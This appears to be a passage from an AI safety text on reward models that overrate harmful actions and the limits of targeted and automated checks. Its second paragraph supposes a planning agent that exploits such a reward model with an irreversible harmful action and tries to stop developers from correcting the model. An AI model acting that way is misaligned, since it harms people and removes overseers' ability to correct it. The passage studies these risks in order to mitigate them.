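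One objection to targeted comparisons is that nobody can list every exploit in advance. Automated searches reduce the need for a list, but they also miss some errors. The method in He et al. can explain only differences that appear in the responses it reads. In the experiment by Formenti et al., about half of the pairs that the trained models ranked wrongly fell below the threshold for disagreement. Developers may not need a complete list, because a reward model can apply a lesson to new topics, although the models that Puri and Prakash trained did so with a harmful lesson. New labels also repeat any fault in the annotators' judgement.

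In the thought experiment about a perfect but expensive reward signal, an agent that can plan may find a harmful action that the reward model overrates and carry it out before anyone has labelled a similar action. If the harm is irreversible, a correct label comes too late. The agent might even foresee that developers will correct the reward model and try to stop them, because the correction would lead to outcomes that the current reward model scores lower.

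This objection is much weaker for a chatbot whose responses developers can sample and label before release. For an agent that acts in the world, developers could review its plans before it carries them out, test it in a simulation, or penalize unfamiliar outcomes. Recognizing that an outcome is unfamiliar should be easier than judging how good it is, but a capable agent may also find unfamiliar outcomes that a detector misses.
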